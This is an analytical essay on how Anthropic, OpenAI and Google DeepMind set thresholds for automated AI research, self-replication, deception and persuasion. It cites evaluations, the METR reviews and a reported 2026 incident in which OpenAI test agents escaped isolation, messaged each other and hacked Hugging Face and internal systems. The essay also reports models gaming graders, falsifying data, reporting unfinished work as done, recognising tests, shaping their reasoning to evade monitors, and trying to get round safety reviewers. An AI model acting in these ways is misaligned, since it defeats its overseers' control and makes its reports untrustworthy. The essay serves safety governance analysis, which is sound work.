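Anthropic had also told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold. It labelled the key table as capabilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might have nudged staff towards answers that made the model look weaker.

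The follow-up was also uneven, because Anthropic asked only the five people whose first answers implied more risk to clarify. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR (2026) also found in its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had counted that person as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this and removed the point from its updated review.

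METR distrusted such surveys more generally because its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it doubt that people can accurately judge the effect on their own work. For the same reason, the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview could be too high or too low.

METR also argued that AI could dramatically speed up progress before it fully automated research. Models might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results, while senior researchers still chose the overall direction. Anthropic's threshold covers this case through its condition on the pace of progress, but the February report mostly gave evidence about whether models could replace senior researchers.

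METR's criticism is more credible because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and so had no need to prove the company wrong. However, this pilot review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

### Mythos Preview and Mythos 5

The evidence for Mythos Preview was more worrying. In a new survey, one of 18 staff thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not ask them to clarify their answers this time, though it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

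Anthropic also compared its models' recent progress with their earlier progress, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Depending on where it divided the two periods, capabilities were rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. Most of that range is above the doubling in the threshold, but Anthropic gave four reasons for not counting it:

- Staff who had worked on the main advances said that AI had not helped them significantly.
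- The index shows how earlier models affected the making of Mythos Preview, not how Mythos Preview will affect its successors.
- A fourfold gain in productivity should produce less than a doubling of progress.
- When Anthropic investigated early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself, the contributions turned out to be real but smaller than they had seemed.

The first reason matters most, but Anthropic admits it is also the hardest to support with public evidence, because the details are commercially sensitive. The second reason is correct, but it means the index can show a model's effect on research only after the company has used that model to build the next one.

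Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement, concluding from conversations with employees and observations of their work that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. In one of the failures the company described, the model tried to make some code faster, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code to get a lucky measurement. In a human researcher this would show poor judgement, which is hard to detect with tests that reward only the best score. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

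In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was also below the line. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports an index score of 161.3, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. Both models were above the old trend by a similar amount. Anthropic took this as a sign that capabilities had jumped once and then returned to their usual pace, since a feedback loop would have pushed Mythos 5 further above the trend. That reading is reasonable, but it is based on only two models, and the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlap heavily.

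Anthropic also measures internally how much AI speeds up its research, but it withholds most of these measures for competitive reasons. It reported that they showed a meaningful speed-up, mostly in carrying out engineering work, but well short of a doubling. To show why Mythos 5 could not replace researchers, Anthropic cited a sample of 886 everyday uses. In 41 of these, the model presented an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it was not.

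METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it wanted more time, tests and information to be confident. Outside tests alone could no longer show that a model was below the line, and METR's view depended partly on what Anthropic had told it.

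### Model 2 and the August Risk Report

Anthropic's August report covered a more capable model, which the company called Model 2 and used only internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release it but was not slowing development broadly. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a personal technology blog, the company rated the risk from automated research "low", with noticeably less conviction than before. It had rated this risk "very low" in February.

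Mowshowitz describes CoBench, a new test in the report that gives a clearer idea of how far models are from the line. Models have to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic believes that a model scoring 85% would be able to replace its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Model 2 closed about a quarter of the gap between Mythos Preview and the 85% mark.

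The scores probably understate how many such problems the models can diagnose, because Anthropic removed those that Mythos Preview already solved reliably. But diagnosing known problems is only part of research, and a model that did it perfectly might still be bad at deciding which problems to work on. Mowshowitz agreed that Claude could not yet replace Anthropic's researchers, but he thought the more useful question was how close it was, and he called 62.8% remarkably high.

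### Astra and OpenAI's High level

OpenAI tests for self-improvement partly with problems from its own research. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model scored 78.05% on 41 real research bugs, equivalent to solving 32 of them. OpenAI described this score as below an indicative threshold for High.

The test has only 41 debugging problems, so each is worth about 2.4 percentage points, and chance alone could easily move the score by six or seven points. If the indicative threshold were 85%, Astra would have needed to solve three more problems to reach it.

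OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps its researchers, but the bug test measures only one of the skills that would make a model helpful. Even if a good assistant could double a researcher's output, that would be less than the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported from Mythos Preview. Their estimates may be inflated and come from a different company, but they suggest that High is not out of reach. A leading model may already meet the definition on a plain reading.

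OpenAI had little financial reason to deny that Astra has reached High in automated AI research, because the only required response is security controls, and OpenAI already needs strong ones for Astra because of its cybersecurity rating. A more likely problem is that its tests do not fully capture the help it was trying to measure.

### How much of the research AI already does

In June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic's research institute, describes agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. It also reports that the length of task a model can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. That is eightfold growth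 per year, up from about 3.3-fold.

These figures show that Anthropic is already close to part of the situation METR described, in which AI carries out the work and people direct it. They do not show that AI does 80% of the research, because a model can write most of the code while people decide what to build and whether the results mean anything. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes that half four times as fast, the whole project finishes only 1.6 times as fast.

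Effects in other fields seem much smaller so far. Mowshowitz reports that one robotics researcher interviewed by Anthropic estimated a speed-up of about 10%, and that people in biotechnology saw little effect because physical work limits them. This supports Anthropic's decision to start with AI research. METR also thought it likely that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this explicitly.

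### Whether the line marks the danger or comes too late

Anthropic can defend its high threshold by pointing to the danger it fears most, in which automated research compounds and progress keeps accelerating. In the August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic describes effective gains between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. It calls a doubling of the pace a "potential early warning", not evidence that the danger has arrived. On this view, a lower threshold would mostly catch good coding tools, and developers would have to apply very costly security to models that made engineers more productive but posed little danger of runaway progress.

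This is a good reason not to require the heaviest safeguards at the old entry-level line. But the warning may not come very early. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, an 81-fold gain in one year equals two years' normal progress, and a thousandfold gain equals just over three. The mildest version of the danger is therefore not far beyond the threshold. If progress compounds, a company could cover that distance before it finished confirming the warning.

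A doubling takes time to confirm because a model's effect on research appears mainly in later models. Anthropic's policy reduces this problem by letting the company act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed. But the company would have to base that expectation on surveys, internal measures and staff judgement, which are kinds of evidence that METR found weak or that outsiders cannot see.

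The safeguards also need to be ready before a model reaches the line because, according to Anthropic's own recommendations, AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. Mowshowitz thought that in August the company was not close to completing all its planned measures, and that they would not be enough anyway. One of these measures is to log and analyse all critical AI development work. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says a researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught this almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

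A company can introduce a partial safeguard while its model is still below the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic added filters that detect requests for work on frontier AI development, such as designing systems to train large models, and pass them to a weaker model. It worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. The filters also protect Anthropic from competitors, and they do not slow its own research.

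These lines do not look out of reach. Models are approaching some of them, and by a plain reading may have reached OpenAI's High level. The stronger objection is that a developer has few obligations until a model reaches a point where delay would be very dangerous. A developer could keep the high threshold and add lower ones. Anthropic says in its policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards "may be sensible", but as of July 2026 it had not added any.

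Drawing on METR's review, Anthropic could set a threshold at the point where models carry out all the engineering and experiments for a typical project under human direction, and could track efficiency gains and research spending as earlier signs. An easier trigger would be the point when a company's tests can no longer rule out the higher threshold. Anthropic reached that point with Opus 4.6. Rather than pause, Anthropic could commit to an outside review of its evidence on automated research, even while its models are below the line. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can already request such a review but did not for the August report.

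## Can deception, misalignment and self-replication have a threshold?

Developers can test for automated AI research by giving a model research to do. Misalignment is harder to test for, because it concerns what a model tends to do and not only what it can do. A model that could sabotage its developer's work might never try, while a weaker one might try often and fail. Deception involves both ability and tendency, and it can spoil the tests for every other danger. Self-replication is mainly an ability, so it should be the easiest of these dangers to give a threshold, and OpenAI and Anthropic both once had one.

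### Ability and tendency

Anthropic separates ability from tendency in its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). A misaligned model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic assesses these separately and then forms an overall judgement. As a formula, the reasoning would be:

risk of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

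Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will try to copy itself out of the company this year, and security would stop nine in ten such attempts. The risk that the model succeeds is then 1 in 10,000. A capability threshold mostly concerns the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives no information about whether the model will try.

If a model is good at hiding its actions, its attempts are more likely to succeed. Its developer is also less likely to have noticed earlier attempts, and so will underestimate how often it tries.

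Developers need different evidence for what a model can do and what it tends to do. One success proves that a model can do something, but no number of harmless runs proves that it will never misbehave. If a model misbehaves in one of every 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss the problem about 99% of the time, but a company that runs ten million tasks should expect about 100 cases.

That calculation assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman worried that a model trying to defeat its developer's safeguards could misbehave so rarely that it never did so during testing. He concluded that behavioural tests cannot provide strong evidence that a model is not scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate).

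Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model might behave well for months to avoid getting caught, which would make its good record poor evidence of its aims. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, because models that were bad at keeping secrets would have slipped up and given some warning. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because that model was a larger step up in ability than previous releases.

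### How replication and autonomy lost their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included a Model Autonomy category with four risk levels. What OpenAI could do with a model depended on its risk level after safeguards.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when someone instructs it to | Release it |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a cloud server or finishing a paid freelance task | Release it |
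| High | Do open-ended machine learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Keep developing it, but not release it |
| Critical | Survive profitably and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, or copy itself out past current security, or do AI research fully autonomously | Neither release it nor develop it further |

A model could therefore reach Critical through replication alone. OpenAI reasoned that such a model would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

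In 2025 OpenAI split the category into three. AI Self-improvement kept its thresholds, while autonomous replication and long-range autonomy became Research Categories. OpenAI pointed out that it used different tests for self-improvement than for the other two, which is a good reason to separate them. A model could be excellent at machine learning engineering but unable to earn money or keep a server running. But OpenAI could have split the category and still kept the old sentence about replication as a separate threshold. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to stop developing a model that could survive and replicate in the wild, whereas the only response it lists in the 2025 rules is to move replication back to the tracked list.

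Anthropic removed its replication threshold in two steps. Its 2023 policy called for testing models on tasks that were simpler than full replication but used some of the same abilities. Each task would take a competent specialist roughly two to eight hours. A model that passed the tests would have required stricter safeguards. The company replaced this threshold with the weaker checkpoint in October 2024, and the 2026 rewrite has no checkpoint for replication.

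Anthropic still examines this danger. Its assessment of Mythos Preview covered six routes to harm, including "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", in which a model copies itself out of the company and runs independently. Anthropic argues that this route is unlikely to lead to disaster, but it no longer names a capability that would oblige it to do more.

### What tests of replication have found

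In April 2025, the same month OpenAI demoted replication, Black and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of replication tests. They divided replication into four stages: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's systems, installing the copy on another computer, and keeping it running for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models on them.

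The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent cloud computers but struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves, but were improving fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents UK test results with the same pattern, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other tasks.

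A model that can do most of the parts may still be far from doing the whole. If replication takes four stages and a model has the same independent chance p of completing each one, then:

chance of completing all four = p⁴

With a 60% success rate at each stage, the model completes all four only 13% of the time. At 90%, it completes them 66% of the time. Raising the success rate at each stage by half makes full replication about five times as likely, so a model could go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding within one or two model generations. Even a model that succeeds 13% of the time has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

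*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) cites figures from the UK institute showing that models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute found no models that tried to replicate spontaneously in these tests. In other controlled tests, models have tried to copy themselves, but usually only when something specific in the situation prompted them.

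Researchers still disagree about how close models are to full autonomous replication. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, compares RepliBench, which covers many separate tasks, with a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, which tested fewer but more complete scenarios. The review rates Pan and colleagues' results as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. Neither study showed a model sustaining itself without human help against a realistic series of obstacles. Both tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their results are now old.

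Newer tests come closer to what a threshold would need. *SOCK* (2025) defines levels of replication and persistence and scores models in a reproducible command-line environment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests whether agents tend to replicate. In one scenario, researchers ask agents to balance the load on a computer service, which gives them an ordinary reason to make copies. In another, an automatic process keeps shutting services down, and researchers check whether the agents replicate under that threat.

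This work weakens the case for leaving replication without a threshold. A developer could set one at the point where a model completes every step of replication in a realistic closed environment, within a stated number of attempts. OpenAI could fairly reply that this still would not show how replication leads to thousands of deaths. But a developer doesn't need to know what an uncontrolled copy would do to want stronger security in place before a model can replicate.

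The missing evidence about tendency matters less for self-replication than for misalignment. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes agents that replicate on their own initiative from agents that people deliberately release to spread. In the second case, a person supplies the intention, so a test of ability is enough to show the danger.

### What developers have in place of a threshold

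OpenAI lists "potential responses" for its Research Categories. If it discovered that a model had the ability or tendency to undermine safeguards, and the model was also High or Critical in a Tracked Category, OpenAI would require its safety argument to hold up despite that ability or tendency. This is one of the few places where a framework attaches a consequence to a tendency, but OpenAI does not specify how strong the tendency would have to be or commit to measuring it regularly.

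Stein-Perlman noticed a larger gap in the 2025 framework, where only the cybersecurity category clearly triggered safeguards against misalignment. He tentatively wished that internal use of a model rated High in self-improvement would trigger them too. There is good reason for this, since a model that does much of a company's research has many chances to interfere with it.

Even when the safeguards apply, the standard is loose. OpenAI lists five claims it could make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm:

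- The model cannot carry out the necessary tasks by itself.
- It reliably applies human values in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and automated systems would detect and stop the harm.
- The system around the model does not give it the means to cause the harm.

OpenAI must support at least one of these claims for each plausible route to severe harm that it knows of. Stein-Perlman was very concerned about the claims that rely on the model's values and obedience, because OpenAI seemed to think behavioural tests could establish them. The claims about oversight and system design could hold even if the model had bad intentions, but he expected OpenAI's evidence for them to have serious flaws.

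Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned systems, but it mainly requires reporting. The standard that Anthropic recommends for the industry gets stricter as models improve. At first, a developer can argue that its models are too weak to carry out catastrophic sabotage. Later, it will probably need some combination of monitoring, limits on what models can access inside the company, and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee meeting this standard because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, which would make their safety harder to show as the need to show it grows.

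Google DeepMind came closest to setting a threshold for deception in February 2025, when it proposed two levels of "instrumental reasoning". The levels depended on whether a model understood its situation and could act stealthily enough to undermine human control. At the lower level, the company planned to have automated systems monitor the model's reasoning. At the higher level, that monitoring would no longer be enough, and the company was still researching what to do. These levels were useful because they tied a model's ability to the failure of a particular safeguard.

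The September 2025 revision attached misalignment protocols to the thresholds for automated research, so it could miss a model that was excellent at concealment but only moderately good at research.

### The Hugging Face incident

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not yet reliably combine the abilities needed for loss of control in sequence, in real environments and over long periods. By July, OpenAI's agents had done some of this for days without anyone asking them to.

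OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident during a test of how well the company's models could exploit software flaws. Agents that should have been working alone got past the controls isolating them, exchanged messages and reached the internet. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure to look for solutions to their tasks. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI says most of the activity came from an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

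The agents were mostly trying to pass a very hard test, and do not seem to have started with a plan to escape human control. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had the right answer by cheating, but believed that the grader would require more proof. They kept attacking outside systems for days without gaining any marks.

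OpenAI identified four patterns behind this behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group, while others refused to take part.

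These differences show how hard it would be to assign a model a single tendency. In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate of attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A threshold for tendency would have to specify the test conditions. Otherwise, a developer could choose conditions that gave the result it wanted.

OpenAI had run the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability, and its monitors of the models' written reasoning were not running during these tests. Cybersecurity was the only category that could have triggered safeguards against misalignment. The framework required them for the "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in that category, but a test of a research model does not clearly count as deployment, so the requirement offered little protection while OpenAI was measuring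 the models' cybersecurity ability.

OpenAI also missed early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent communicating with others and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff fixed the immediate problems. The leaders who handled the outage did not understand how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the break-in at Hugging Face to its own models. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

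Anthropic and Meta had the same problem as OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that both companies disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release.

### What the training pause shows

OpenAI used its two-week training pause after the incident to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

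One reading is that OpenAI did not need a threshold for misalignment, because it had none and still stopped when it saw a serious problem. It also responded to details that nobody would have put in a threshold beforehand, such as agents adopting one another's goals. No regulator seems to have forced it to stop. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official says OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it would delay Astra.

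But a threshold was part of the reason for the slowdown. OpenAI attributed it to both the incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, the level at which the company's framework calls for a halt. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September, though, the company said the two-week pause came after the incident and served to harden its training infrastructure.

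The timing of OpenAI's response is stronger evidence that something was missing. OpenAI acted about two months after its staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and by then its models had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI concludes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and it calls the incident a "warning shot".

A threshold for dangerous ability might not have helped, because OpenAI would have had to predict that a model at this level would behave this way, and it had underestimated the model. A rule about behaviour would have been more useful. If staff had been required to stop a run whenever an agent left its permitted environment, they would have stopped this one about six weeks before the break-in. The rule would have to ignore minor cases, because models take small shortcuts so often that a company that stopped for each one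 could not finish training.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind, but only after an accident showed why it was needed. When its monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This works as a binding threshold for a model's behavior.

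### Astra's better behaviour and weaker monitorability

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, makes it harder to know how well such a rule will work. OpenAI released it on 3 September and reported that it was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which much of the evidence supports. To see how Astra would behave as a coding agent, OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final step, and had both models complete that step in a simulated workspace. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

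| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated staff tasks with a flag at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Simulated staff tasks with a flag at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Attempts to get round a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | None |
| Attempts to get round warnings in a workplace setting | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks on a decoy during very hard hacking tasks | 56% | None |
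| Simulated staff tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Neither model received a flag at level 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. With no cases in 54,218 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, ten million similar tasks would produce around 550 cases.

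OpenAI designed the decoy test, or honeypot, after the Hugging Face incident. It gave the models the hardest hacking tasks and planted a target outside the assignment that would yield the answer. OpenAI reports that it did not train Astra on honeypots like this one, so the drop from 56% to zero is some evidence that Astra had learned to stay within bounds generally. But the drop could also mean that Astra was better at recognising traps. OpenAI looked for reasoning about traps and warns that the result is limited evidence about other tasks.

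Outside testers found more mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered whether the setting was a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real one. In another test, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

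Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, rising to 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort. Given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

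A model that knows it is in a test may still be well behaved. When OpenAI removed the staff tasks in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. But this check can only detect awareness that a model puts into words.

Astra's reasoning is also less informative than Sol's. OpenAI relies partly on a model's chain of thought to find out why it acts as it does. The company found that Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often omitted signs of misbehaviour, and that Astra had much more control over what it wrote. In reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not want its models to have this ability, because a model that can shape its reasoning could also hide its intentions.

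Monitoring still works. In one set of sabotage tests, a specialised monitor with access to Astra's actions as well as its reasoning missed almost nothing. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. Still, the situation resembles the one Google DeepMind described in its higher instrumental reasoning level, where automated monitoring of a model's reasoning is no longer enough.

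OpenAI decided that Astra's better alignment justified releasing it despite the weaker monitoring. But the two findings are connected. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the staff tasks partly by reading chains of thought, so a model with less revealing reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Sol's 73 flags would represent about 91 real cases and Astra's 34 about 85, and nearly all of the improvement would disappear. The real difference in detection may be much smaller, because seriously destructive actions are often obvious without the reasoning. OpenAI would need to measure that difference to know how much of the 53% fall in serious flags reflected better behaviour.

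OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. This is close to a threshold for deception, but OpenAI has not stated the limit.

### What a workable threshold could measure

One option is to measure a model's ability to deceive. Testers can tell the model to hide its reasoning or sabotage a task and see how often monitors catch it. They would not have to wait for the model to misbehave unprompted, and could repeat the test on every new model. Above a certain score, the developer could no longer use clean chains of thought as its main evidence of safety, and would need stronger isolation or another form of monitoring.

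The objection is that a deceptive model could deliberately fail the test. Astra can already underperform without detection when testers tell it to, so a low score would not be fully reassuring. A high score would not prove bad intentions either, because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following instructions to hide something. A high score is therefore a poor reason to halt development, but a good reason to stop relying on a safeguard that the model can defeat.

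A developer could instead set a limit on incidents. For example, it might have to pause if serious flags exceeded 50 per 100,000 tasks, or after a single confirmed break-out. Astra's rate in the simulation was about 63 per 100,000 and Sol's about 135, so both would have exceeded this hypothetical limit. A limit on incidents is based on what models do, and a single serious case is fairly easy to recognise.

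But the incident rate depends on how hard the developer looks. Better monitoring would find more incidents and might force a company to pause, so a company could seem safer by monitoring less. Outside auditors could reduce this problem by planting known examples of misbehaviour and checking how many the monitor caught. Such audits would not solve the problem of rare disasters, because a model might cause no incidents before a catastrophic one.

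The remaining option is to make the lack of a convincing safety case the trigger. Once a model was capable enough for sabotage to be plausible, its developer would have to make such a case or stop. Anthropic set a precedent by requiring an affirmative case about misalignment at its lower threshold for automated research, though it no longer does. OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training runs goes further because it would apply even if a model had not reached a particular level.

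This approach handles uncertainty best, because a developer that could no longer trust its tests would have to admit that its case had failed. It also depends most on who judges the case. A company under commercial pressure could accept a weak argument, and a very strict reviewer could reject every argument, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a capable model has no hidden aims.

These measures would work better together. A test of the ability to deceive could determine when a developer must produce a full safety case, and a serious incident could require it to stop and reconsider a case it had already accepted. Outside reviewers would still have to judge the safety case, but the company would no longer choose when to make it. OpenAI could begin by publishing the limit on monitorability that it says it will not cross, the test it will use, and what it will do if a model fails.

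## Does persuasion belong among the severe dangers?

A deceptive model misleads the people who test and supervise it, while a persuasive one can influence anyone who talks to it, often on behalf of whoever operates it. OpenAI's 2023 framework treated these as a single danger, with a tracked category called Persuasion that included tests of deception and of social engineering (tricking people into giving away money, access or secrets). OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for much the same danger.

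### Persuasion in OpenAI's first framework

In 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, along with cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. It defined the risk as convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a long one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, whereas a model could produce any content within its ability with almost no effort. It therefore defined each risk level by the kind of human persuasion that would become easy to produce.

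| Level | What the model's content could match | What OpenAI expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible impact, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable paper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Significant help to biased journalism, voter turnout campaigns and ordinary scams, like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
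| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections and democratic outcomes |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

As in the other tracked categories, OpenAI could release a model rated Medium but not one rated High, and a Critical rating would have stopped development.

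Persuasion never fitted very well with the rest of OpenAI's 2023 framework, which defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for many people. A model that changed the result of an election would have been rated High even if it caused no harm on that scale.

### How OpenAI's models scored

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, barely reached Medium risk for persuasion, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*. OpenAI compared articles and chatbots generated by the model with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The AI content was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, which was enough to cross a threshold OpenAI had registered in advance. OpenAI rated the model Low in the three other categories, so its persuasion rating alone made it Medium risk overall.

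The voice version stayed at Low. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races and measured how far audio clips and live conversations shifted their party preferences. AI clips had 78% of the effect of clips recorded by people, and AI conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, the effects were 0.8% for the conversations and −0.72% for the clips, so very little of the change seems to have lasted.

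OpenAI's o1, a later reasoning model, also received a Medium rating. The company's framework allowed it to release models with that rating, but Coggins and colleagues criticise the release, citing allegations that persuasive abilities at this level had already contributed to numerous deaths.

OpenAI gave its reasoning model o3-mini the same rating. The *o3-mini System Card* describes a test based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI collected persuasive replies by forum users and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators scored the replies from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 evaluations. A reply by GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of being rated above a randomly chosen human reply.

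The company's other tests had models try to persuade other models. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get a donation from GPT-4o, which has been told that it has just received $100. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without noticing the manipulation. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, reports that GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations and won the codeword game 72% of the time. It often asked for only two or three dollars, so it raised less money in total than another OpenAI system that succeeded less often, and it is unclear which of the two is the better con artist.

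These two games were the only persuasion tests listed for GPT-4.5, and neither had a human target. OpenAI rated the model Medium for persuasion but wrote that it was reconsidering its approach, because real-world persuasion also depends on how content is personalised, how widely it is distributed and how people encounter it over time. OpenAI removed the persuasion category two months later.

### Was any model close to High?

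OpenAI did not think persuasion belonged among the severe dangers. It judged that o3-mini did not outperform the best human writers or reach the High threshold. No model in the ChangeMyView test showed clearly superhuman performance, which the company set well above the 95th percentile.

The gap to the 95% mark is larger than it looks in percentiles. If the scores of human and AI replies follow bell curves of equal width, AI replies that beat a random human reply 80% to 90% of the time are on average about 1.2 to 1.8 standard deviations better than human ones. Winning 95% of the time would require a lead of about 2.3 standard deviations.

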